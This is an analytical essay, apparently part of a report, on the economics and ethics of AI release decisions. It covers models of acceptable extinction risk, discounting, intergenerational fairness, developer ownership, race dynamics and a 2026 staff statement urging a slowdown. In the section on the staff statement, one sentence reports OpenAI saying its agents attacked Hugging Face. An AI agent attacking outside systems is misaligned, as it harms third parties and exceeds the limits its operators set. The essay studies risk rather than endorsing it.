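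Welfare is probably not proportional to consumption. Extra spending does less for people who are already rich, so a small fall in consumption takes away only their least valuable purchases, while extinction takes away everything that makes life worth living. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. On that basis, a 2 percent fall in consumption is as bad as losing a third of a percent of one's life. The table gives the cut in extinction risk that would justify a one-year delay, under three assumptions about how consumption affects welfare.

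| Consumption of the later generation | Welfare proportional to consumption | Each doubling adds the same welfare | Welfare has an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's American average | 2 points | 0.33 points | 0.33 points |
| Twice as much (in 35 years) | 2 points | 0.30 points | 0.15 points |
| Ten times as much (in 116 years) | 2 points | 0.24 points | 0.03 points |

The calculation assumes that the delay permanently reduces the risk. If the delay only postpones the same danger by a year, later generations lose the growth and get almost no extra safety in return. The calculation also assumes that the delay doesn't change the number of people or leave them exposed to some other danger for longer.

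The threshold also depends on how much growth a delay prevents. If AI would have raised growth to 10 percent, a year's delay would lower later consumption by about 7 percent and raise the threshold at today's American income from 0.33 points to about 1.3. One company's decision has a much smaller effect, so the threshold for a model that contributed a twentieth of ordinary growth would be about 0.02 points.

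Delay loses far less if growth has a ceiling. Suppose consumption grows at 2 percent for 200 years, until people are about 50 times richer, and then stops growing. A year's delay means they reach the ceiling a year late. If humanity lasts 10,000 years, the delay loses only about one part in 10,000 of all future consumption, so cutting risk by 0.01 percentage points would justify it even if welfare were proportional to consumption. Bostrom makes a version of this argument with a far longer future.

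### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Jones calculates how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Running it for one more year is worthwhile if the extra growth divided by the risk is at least the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life is worth six years of consumption today, so the highest acceptable risk is 10 percent divided by six, or about 1.7 percent a year.

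If the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year, society should therefore never start running the AI. At 1 percent, it should start, then stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same welfare, people need to become 55 times richer, so the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If welfare has an upper limit, such that even infinite wealth would make today's average American only a sixth better off, people may need to become only 57 percent richer, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

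His second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, and adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. Welfare has an upper limit in the last two columns, but extra consumption loses value faster in the last one.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | Almost no upper limit on welfare | Upper limit | Upper limit, faster loss of value |
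|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra purchases do. A person is accepting a chance of dying early in exchange for a chance of living longer.

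When Jones discounts the future less, these limits fall if AI brings only wealth but rise if it also halves the death rate. The limit for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1, while the limit with halved mortality rises from 30.4 percent to 91.2. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and with little discounting those additional people dominate the result. In another of his examples, the number of births is fixed and doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a 50 percent risk, but the population still doubles. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, the total number of years lived would stay the same, and most of the impersonal case for the gamble would disappear.

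Jones leaves out the option of pausing to make AI safer, which Houlden (2024) added in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. A correction in August 2025 reported an error in the search for the best length of pause. With the repaired code, some pause was optimal in cases where the original results were wrong.

The first model also shows why generations might disagree about how much risk to accept. If welfare has an upper limit, people twice as rich as today's Americans would value a year of life at 13 times their consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of only 0.8 percent for the same 10 percent growth. People with half of today's American consumption would accept 4 percent. A poor generation can therefore reasonably accept a risk that its rich descendants would have refused.

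### Whether growth shortens a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slower progress may not be the safe choice, because the world already contains technologies that could destroy it.

Suppose that at the present level of technology the risk of extinction is 0.2 percent a year, and that humanity needs 100 years to develop technology that removes the danger. The chance of extinction before then is 18 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 9.5 percent. If progress stops, the yearly risk continues and extinction is eventually certain. Wealth also helps, because richer societies lose less by giving up some consumption for safety. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites signs that societies have been making this trade for decades,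 such as the growing share of research devoted to health and the rising cost of safety rules in the United States.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish this "state risk", which comes from living with dangerous technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing something new. Switching on an AI system with unknown abilities is a transition risk. If ten such experiments each carry a 1 percent risk, the total risk is the same whether they take one year or ten, so speed does not directly change it. Speed can increase the total if running the experiments together is more dangerous than running them one after another.

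Their case for speed also assumes that governments strike the best possible balance between consumption and safety. If safety rules tighten on a fixed timetable instead, dangerous technology can arrive before the rules do. In one of their examples, humanity might have survived without acceleration, but acceleration makes eventual catastrophe certain. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected to an early version of the argument, saying that a country afraid of conquest will spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is. This objection seems serious in the case of AI, where developers and governments are openly racing.

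*Summary: High risk, low reward* reports another objection from David Thorstad. Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treats consumption as the cause of danger, but in practice the worst dangers probably come from new technology, so a richer society might not be able to make itself safe by spending more. The later version partly answers this objection by making the risk depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

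This result does little to settle release decisions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that it has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate AI deployment when development continues at the same pace. A developer that holds back one finished model does not stop technological progress, so it can't prolong the dangerous period by much.

### Discounting

Discounting matters much more over centuries than over one lifetime. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths 100 years from now, about 370 deaths 200 years from now, or more than two million deaths 500 years from now.

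*Energy policy and the further future* (Parfit, 1983) argues that distance in time has no moral importance in itself. People discount the future for other reasons, and Parfit thought each needed separate treatment. If a harm may never happen, we should multiply it by its probability, which need not fall steadily with time. A smaller sum invested today could compensate victims for a larger financial loss later, but this doesn't justify discounting harms like illness, which money can't undo. Later people may also be richer, which is a reason to care less about adding to their consumption, but not a reason to care less about their lives. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth more consumption to them than to us.

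Clancy asks whether the world should want faster science if it also helps terrorists engineer viruses. He leaves out risks from AI itself, partly because he is concerned with academic science, while a few large companies drive AI progress. He finds that without any risk of extinction, the historical benefits of science would outweigh the danger unless new technology raised the yearly death rate by more than about 0.15 percent.

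Clancy took his risk estimates from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, about half of them specialists and half superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term predictions. After dozens of hours of debate between the two groups, the specialists' forecasts still implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. On the specialists' figures, in one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

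If we discount future welfare at 1 percent a year, a constant level of welfare lasting forever is worth the same as 100 undiscounted years of it, but at 3 percent it is worth only about 33. Two people who accept the specialists' forecasts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how fast AI should progress because they chose different discount rates.

### No customers, claimants or voters

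Future people cannot influence a release by paying, suing or voting. Markets protect them slightly, because an investor who plans to sell her shares in ten years cares what the next owner will expect to earn. But a buyer pays for future profits, and most of what people in 2150 will value about being alive will not add to any company's profits.

Courts offer future generations even less. A person born a century from now may find that the developer no longer exists. Even if it still exists, she faces a problem that living victims of an accident don't. Damages normally aim to put a claimant in the position she would have been in without the wrong, but without the release she would probably never have been born. A judge might well ignore this argument, but a defence lawyer would have a reason to make it.

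Elected governments answer to living voters, who care about their children and grandchildren. That concern covers perhaps the next hundred years, so it does little to protect people from dangers that emerge later or to help distant generations who would benefit from faster research today. The absence of future people therefore favours whatever suits the living, which is not always release.

One substitute for giving future generations a vote is a rule about what living people may do. In a 1983 discussion of nuclear waste, MacLean and Brown describe a test that counts a policy as fair if it exposes future generations to no greater risk than they would face without it. A broader version requires only that they have equal opportunities. An AI release that slightly raised the risk of extinction would fail the first version but might pass the second if it left later people with much better prospects.

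Both versions depend on what would otherwise have happened. If rival companies are about to release similar models, each can say that its own release adds almost nothing to the danger. Every company could then pass the test even though their releases together made the future much less safe.

### Whether the living all gain together

If developers, users and voters all gained from risks that fell on the unborn, the main divide would be between generations. One rough test is to compare the benefits of AI with the value of a life. Jones values the life of a middle-aged American at about $10 million, based on how much money people accept for taking small risks. At that value, the average user in the Stanford survey, who gets a benefit of roughly $1,500 a year from AI tools, should accept an extinction risk of no more than 0.015 percent for a year of that benefit. If a new model made AI 2 percent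 more valuable, she would gain $30 in a year, and her limit for that gain would be about 1 in 330,000.

An employee of the developer who expected to gain $300,000 from the release should accept at most a 3 percent risk of death, or 0.6 percent if her wealth led her to value her own life at $50 million. Someone who gained nothing should accept no risk. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the employee gains while the user and the person with nothing to gain lose, so developers and the public have opposing interests even before future generations are counted. The employee and the user both gain at the expense of future generations only when the risk is tiny, and people who get no benefit lose even then.

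Future generations could still have far more at stake. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so if the whole future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, they are like a developer whose share of the loss from extinction, *h*, is only 0.4 percent. Their share of the benefits, *s*, depends on how long the benefits last. If the release raises welfare by the same percentage for as long as humanity survives, *s* is also 0.4 percent, and their risk limit is right for everyone. If a better model replaces this one within a year or two and the release leaves no lasting gain, the living get all the benefits, and their risk limit is 250 times too high.

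Most individual releases are probably closer to the second case. A rival or a successor would soon have provided much the same benefits, but extinction is permanent. Scientific discoveries are an important exception because later generations inherit them, though somebody else would usually have made the same discoveries a little later.

The interests of present and future generations would conflict most over a system that greatly extended life. In Bostrom's 2026 models, double-digit risks can be worth taking for people alive today because they would otherwise die before a much safer launch. On the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste*, a 100-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Nearly everyone now alive would die during that century, including the developers, their customers and people who had never used AI.

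## People who are both beneficiaries and risk-bearers

Few people only benefit from AI development or only bear its risks. A developer's founders and staff would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Many people outside the company use its products, and some unknowingly own part of it through their pensions.

### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, distinguishes three roles in a decision about risk: decision-makers, beneficiaries and people exposed to the risk. The roles are "distinct but compatible", so one person can have two or all three. His method involves looking for combinations that are ethically problematic.

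| | Say in the release | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who runs the developer | Large | Billions in shares, fame | Her life, most of her wealth |
| Engineer at the developer | Small | Pay and shares | Her life, her job |
| Pension saver | Almost none | A tiny part of the profits | Her life, some of her savings |
| User | None | Use of the system | Her life, harm from errors or misuse |
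| Worker whom AI replaces | None | Cheaper goods, perhaps use of the system | Her life, her wages |
| Person who never uses AI | None | New medicines, safer software | Her life, services she depends on |

Everyone in the table could lose something and everyone could gain something. The differences are in the amounts and in who decides.

A risk isn't fair just because the person bearing it gains something from it. According to the entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people plausibly have a right not to be put at risk by others, but nobody could drive a car if that right had no exceptions. One solution is to allow fair exchanges, in which I may put you at risk by driving because you may do the same to me. More generally, exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system that works to her advantage. Two people who use AI about equally come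 close to meeting this condition. A farmer who never uses AI imposes no comparable risk on the developer, so the exchange is fair to him only if he gets enough in some other way, such as better medicine.

A person can also have several roles and still lose overall. In an earlier example, an employee lost $15,000 a year when her company replaced her with AI. Suppose she has $100,000 of retirement savings in shares, 40 percent of it in companies that depend on AI, and that using AI is worth $1,500 a year to her. Her $40,000 of AI shares would have to rise by almost 34 percent every year to make up for the remaining $13,500.

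### Who owns the developers

American index funds hold shares in every large company, so anyone whose pension is in one owns a little of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that companies tied to AI make up roughly 40 percent of the stock market's value, and that a record third of American wealth is in those same shares. The two figures are unlikely to both be right, because all shares would then make up about five-sixths of American wealth. If the third refers to all shares, about 13 percent of American wealth depends on AI companies, which is still a large share.

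Savers can end up holding these investments without choosing them. SpaceX names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as its competitors in AI. In May the index provider FTSE Russell cleared SpaceX for rapid entry into its main indexes, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives as Wall Street Prepares* (2026). Funds that track an index have to buy whatever is in it.

A saver with a broad stock fund has reasons to be more cautious about a release than the founder of an AI company. If a new model takes $3 billion of profit from a rival, she probably owns shares in both companies and gains nothing. If the model helps attackers shut down banks and airlines, she loses money on her shares in those too. Her interests as a shareholder are closer to the public's than the founder's are.

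Much of OpenAI belongs to a few large investors. By the time OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft had invested $13 billion and held a 27 percent stake worth $135 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. RTTNews' *OpenAI Joins IPO Race With Confidential S-1 Filing* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each. These companies have their own shareholders, so some of OpenAI's value also reaches ordinary savers.

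OpenAI's profits could reach people who own no shares mainly through the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent. Microsoft already had 27 percent in October 2025, so these figures may not account for the shares OpenAI has sold since, which would reduce each stake by about a seventh.

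The OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which may partly explain why it gave so little. In 2026 it pledged another $250 million to help workers and economies cope with AI. But even if the Foundation could sell everything and divide the money equally among everyone in the world, each person would get a one-time payment of about $20.

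OpenAI's restructuring left the public with more if the company does well but much less if it comes to dominate the economy. From 2019, OpenAI limited its investors' returns, and anything above the limit was to go to the non-profit. The restructuring replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. Suppose the old limit had been $1 trillion for all investors together. At OpenAI's March 2026 value of $852 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rule, compared with $222 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI were one day worth $20 trillion, the non-profit would have received $19 trillion under the old rule, compared with $5.2 trillion from the stake.

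Employees can sell their shares before anyone knows how a release will turn out. In June, OpenAI was planning to let its staff sell shares at an $852 billion valuation, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. An employee who sells keeps the money even if a later accident ruins the company. She also has less to gain from the next release, so it is unclear whether selling would make her more or less careful.

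Taxes give the public another share of the benefits. The US federal government takes 21 percent of company profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, so it is probably collecting little from them yet. Employees owe income tax on shares they receive as pay, but a founder owes nothing on the rise in her shares' value unless she sells. Mint reports that OpenAI was talking to the Trump administration in June about the government taking a stake in the company. A stake would give taxpayers a claim on OpenAI's future profits, but the government would lose money whenever it blocked one of the company's models.

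If an Anthropic co-founder with $21 billion in shares pledged to give away 80 percent of them, she would keep $4.2 billion, and a 1 percent fall in the share price would cost her $42 million instead of $210 million. She would gain less personally from a higher share price, but she wouldn't necessarily be more willing to delay a release. If she thinks her donations will save lives, she has good reason to care about the whole $210 million. A charity that expects to receive her shares also benefits from a higher price, even if it campaigns for slower development.

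### If the developers would die too

Some people reject the comparison between AI developers and a factory that pollutes a river. The factory's owners can avoid the pollution by living upstream, but human extinction would kill developers too, so a well-informed developer has no incentive to cause it. On this view, developers take too much risk only because nobody can foresee what AI will do, and research would help more than a tax.

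Ignorance surely explains part of the danger, but AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two reasons why people might knowingly accept a risk of extinction that they strongly dislike.

The expected harm to any one person can be small compared with her gain. In one example, someone can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. She believes that such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, but her own case adds very little to the problem, so she chooses the AI. In another, someone has to choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to cancel the project. She thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this model will destroy humanity. If cancelling would end her career, she would have to care 100 times as much about humanity's future as about her career before she would choose to cancel.

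This second example leaves out her own death, which would give her another reason to cancel. However, AI Impacts points out that in many scenarios the disaster comes decades after the decisions that caused it, so a 60-year-old executive might not live to see it. She may also expect someone else to build the system if she refuses, in which case her sacrifice would achieve very little.

Even if the disaster would come immediately and kill everyone, people would have different reasons for caution because they would gain different amounts from success. If someone's life would become *g* times as good, and she considers only herself, she should accept a risk of death of up to

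1 − 1/*g*.

Her limit is 90 percent if her life would become ten times as good, but only 1 percent if it would become 1 percent better. Because people's lives don't improve in proportion to their money, the last two columns of the table use Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth about six years of average American consumption.

| If the release succeeds, her consumption | Welfare proportional to consumption | Each doubling adds the same welfare | Welfare has an upper limit |
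|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 90% | 28% | 13% |
| Doubles | 50% | 10% | 7.7% |
| Rises by 10% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Rises by 1% | 1.0% | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| Stays the same | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Depending on the column, someone whose consumption would rise tenfold accepts between 80 and 170 times as much risk as someone whose consumption would rise by 1 percent. They would die in the same disaster, but they would disagree about almost every release. Shared danger gives people the same interests only if they also share the gains in roughly similar proportions. (Age matters too, since an older person has fewer years to lose.)

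The table assumes that everyone starts with average American consumption. A founder who already consumes 1,000 times that much gains less welfare from getting richer. If the release would double her consumption, her limit is about 5 percent in the middle column and about 1 in 14,000 in the last one. The argument from shared danger may therefore work better for billionaires than for new employees whose shares could transform their lives. But founders may also want to be first, cure a disease or keep a rival from winning, and being rich doesn't satisfy those ambitions.

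Disasters that leave survivors don't threaten everyone equally. In a pandemic, a founder could move to a remote house and pay for private doctors, while a nurse would have to go to work.

### Why a shared disaster may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026) examines the worry that somebody else will go ahead anyway. In the model, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the mental work that people do. The first to deploy it wins a prize and ends the race.

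Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying the system, *p* the probability that it causes a disaster, and *D* the harm that a disaster would do to each country. The country that deploys first expects

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*.

The other country wins nothing but suffers the same disaster, so it expects −*pD*. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the advantage of being first:

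(1 − *p*)*V* − *I*.

The harm *D* cancels out. In an invented example, the prize is worth $200 billion, deployment costs $10 billion and the probability of disaster is 10 percent.

| Expected result for one country | Disaster costs each $3 trillion | Disaster costs each $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −$130 billion | −$2,830 billion |
| Its rival deploys first | −$300 billion | −$3,000 billion |
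| Advantage of being first | $170 billion | $170 billion |
| Nobody deploys | $0 | $0 |

Both countries would be better off if nobody deployed the system. But if each is sure the other will deploy it, each prefers to go first, even if the disaster would be ten times worse. Tan calls the range of cases like this the "suicide region". It gets larger as *D* grows, because more deployments would leave both countries worse off without becoming less attractive to a country in a race.

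A penalty *F* that only the deploying country pays after causing a disaster does not cancel out, so it reduces that country's advantage in going first by *pF*. In the example, the advantage disappears when *F* reaches $1.7 trillion. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2*D* would make the first country as cautious as a planner who counted both countries' losses. That would be $6 trillion even for the smaller disaster, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

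This proposal would need much less money than Tan's formula implies, because a developer that deployed an uncertified system would certainly lose its deposit, whereas the penalty in the formula applies only if there is a disaster. In the example, a deposit of $170 billion would remove the advantage of going first, and $600 billion would make the developer as cautious as the planner about the smaller disaster. Tan thinks no company or country could afford the required sum, but that may not be true of these lower amounts, given that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public.

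The countries could also agree to share the prize. In the example, going first would no longer be worthwhile if the loser got just over 47 percent of it. Tan cites a windfall clause, a commitment to redistribute the profits of AGI. But in the model the money goes to the losing rival, and the planner counts only the two rivals' losses. Two companies that split the prize could stop racing and still accept a risk that, for everyone else, would far outweigh the benefits.

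The cancellation depends on each side being sure that the other will deploy. If a country thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q*, holding back has an expected cost of *q* × $300 billion for the smaller disaster. It should then deploy only if *q* is above 43 percent, or above 94 percent for the larger disaster. The size of the disaster therefore matters again once a country is unsure what its rival will do. Tan makes the related point that monitoring would let the leader slow down safely if it could confirm that its rival was far behind. But monitoring might instead reveal that the leader was about to finish, and the other side might then rush out an unsafe system.

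Concern about safety can make the race worse. If each side believes its own system has a 5 percent chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 15 percent chance, going first seems to reduce the danger by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $300 billion for the smaller disaster and $3 trillion for the larger one. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

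An ordinary release is much less decisive than deploying AGI is in Tan's model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have many customers, and a company that releases a model a month after its rival can still sell it. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, but both companies paused some of their work after the break-ins of 2026, though only for a few weeks.

### The staff who asked for a brake

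On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several competing developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The list of signatories that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder) reports that the signatories included Amodei, four of Anthropic's other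 co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some of the people who gain most from a higher Anthropic share price therefore publicly supported a plan that could reduce it.

Signing required little sacrifice, however. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down at the time, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. A slowdown that applied to everyone would not make any company lose customers, and it might protect the leading developers from challengers. As in Tan's model, an employee could consistently want everyone to slow down and, failing that, want her own company to be first. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some thought signing could harm their careers.

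Seventy signatories added comments, and they disagree on many points. Jon Wolverton of Google writes that AI "could easily do as much damage to its creators as to anyone else". But he also thinks that competition limits the companies' work on catastrophic risks, so he does not expect the shared danger to make them careful enough. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI writes that individual companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if this is bad for humanity.

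Others worry more about the slowdown itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks it could do more harm than good without careful preparation. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, warns that many proposals for a pause would give a few people control of AI. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't consider the current pace dangerous yet. His colleague Luke Bennett writes that there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", but a patient who needs a new drug within two years would have something to lose.

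These people have similar jobs, and many probably own shares in their employers, so financial interest alone can't explain their views. The signatories are not a representative sample of AI staff. The 533 from Anthropic were about a tenth of the 5,300 employees it had two months later, and the rest may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the statement.

### Control and the ratio of gain to exposure

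Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the OpenAI Foundation does, but only the Foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard notes. The Foundation has a public purpose and no shareholders, which should make it more willing than an ordinary investor to hold back a dangerous model. But nearly everything it hopes to give away depends on OpenAI's value. A 1 percent fall in that value would cost it about $1.7 billion, or 40 times what it gave in grants in 2025.

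Most other people who gain from AI have no such control, and their gains may be too small to justify the risk. Suppose a release raises the value of a developer's shares by 1 percent and gives everyone a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The table again uses a value of $10 million for an ordinary person's life, $50 million for a wealthy engineer's and $30 for a year of slightly better AI tools. It uses $1 billion for a co-founder's life.

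| | Gain from the release | Cost of the risk to her | Gain per dollar of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founder with $21 billion in shares | $210 million | $10,000 | $21,000 |
| Engineer with $5 million in shares | $50,000 | $500 | $100 |
| Saver with $4,000 in shares | $40 | $100 | $0.40 |
| User | $30 | $100 | $0.30 |
| Person who gets no benefit | $0 | $100 | $0 |

At this level of risk, someone who is both a saver and a user gains $70 but still loses overall, so her interests differ from the founder's even though she owns shares and uses the product. If the risk were one in a million, it would cost her only $10, and she would want the release to go ahead.

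The saver cannot stop the release if the risk turns out to be too high for her. If she sold her shares and canceled her subscription, she would give up the $70 and still have the same chance of dying.
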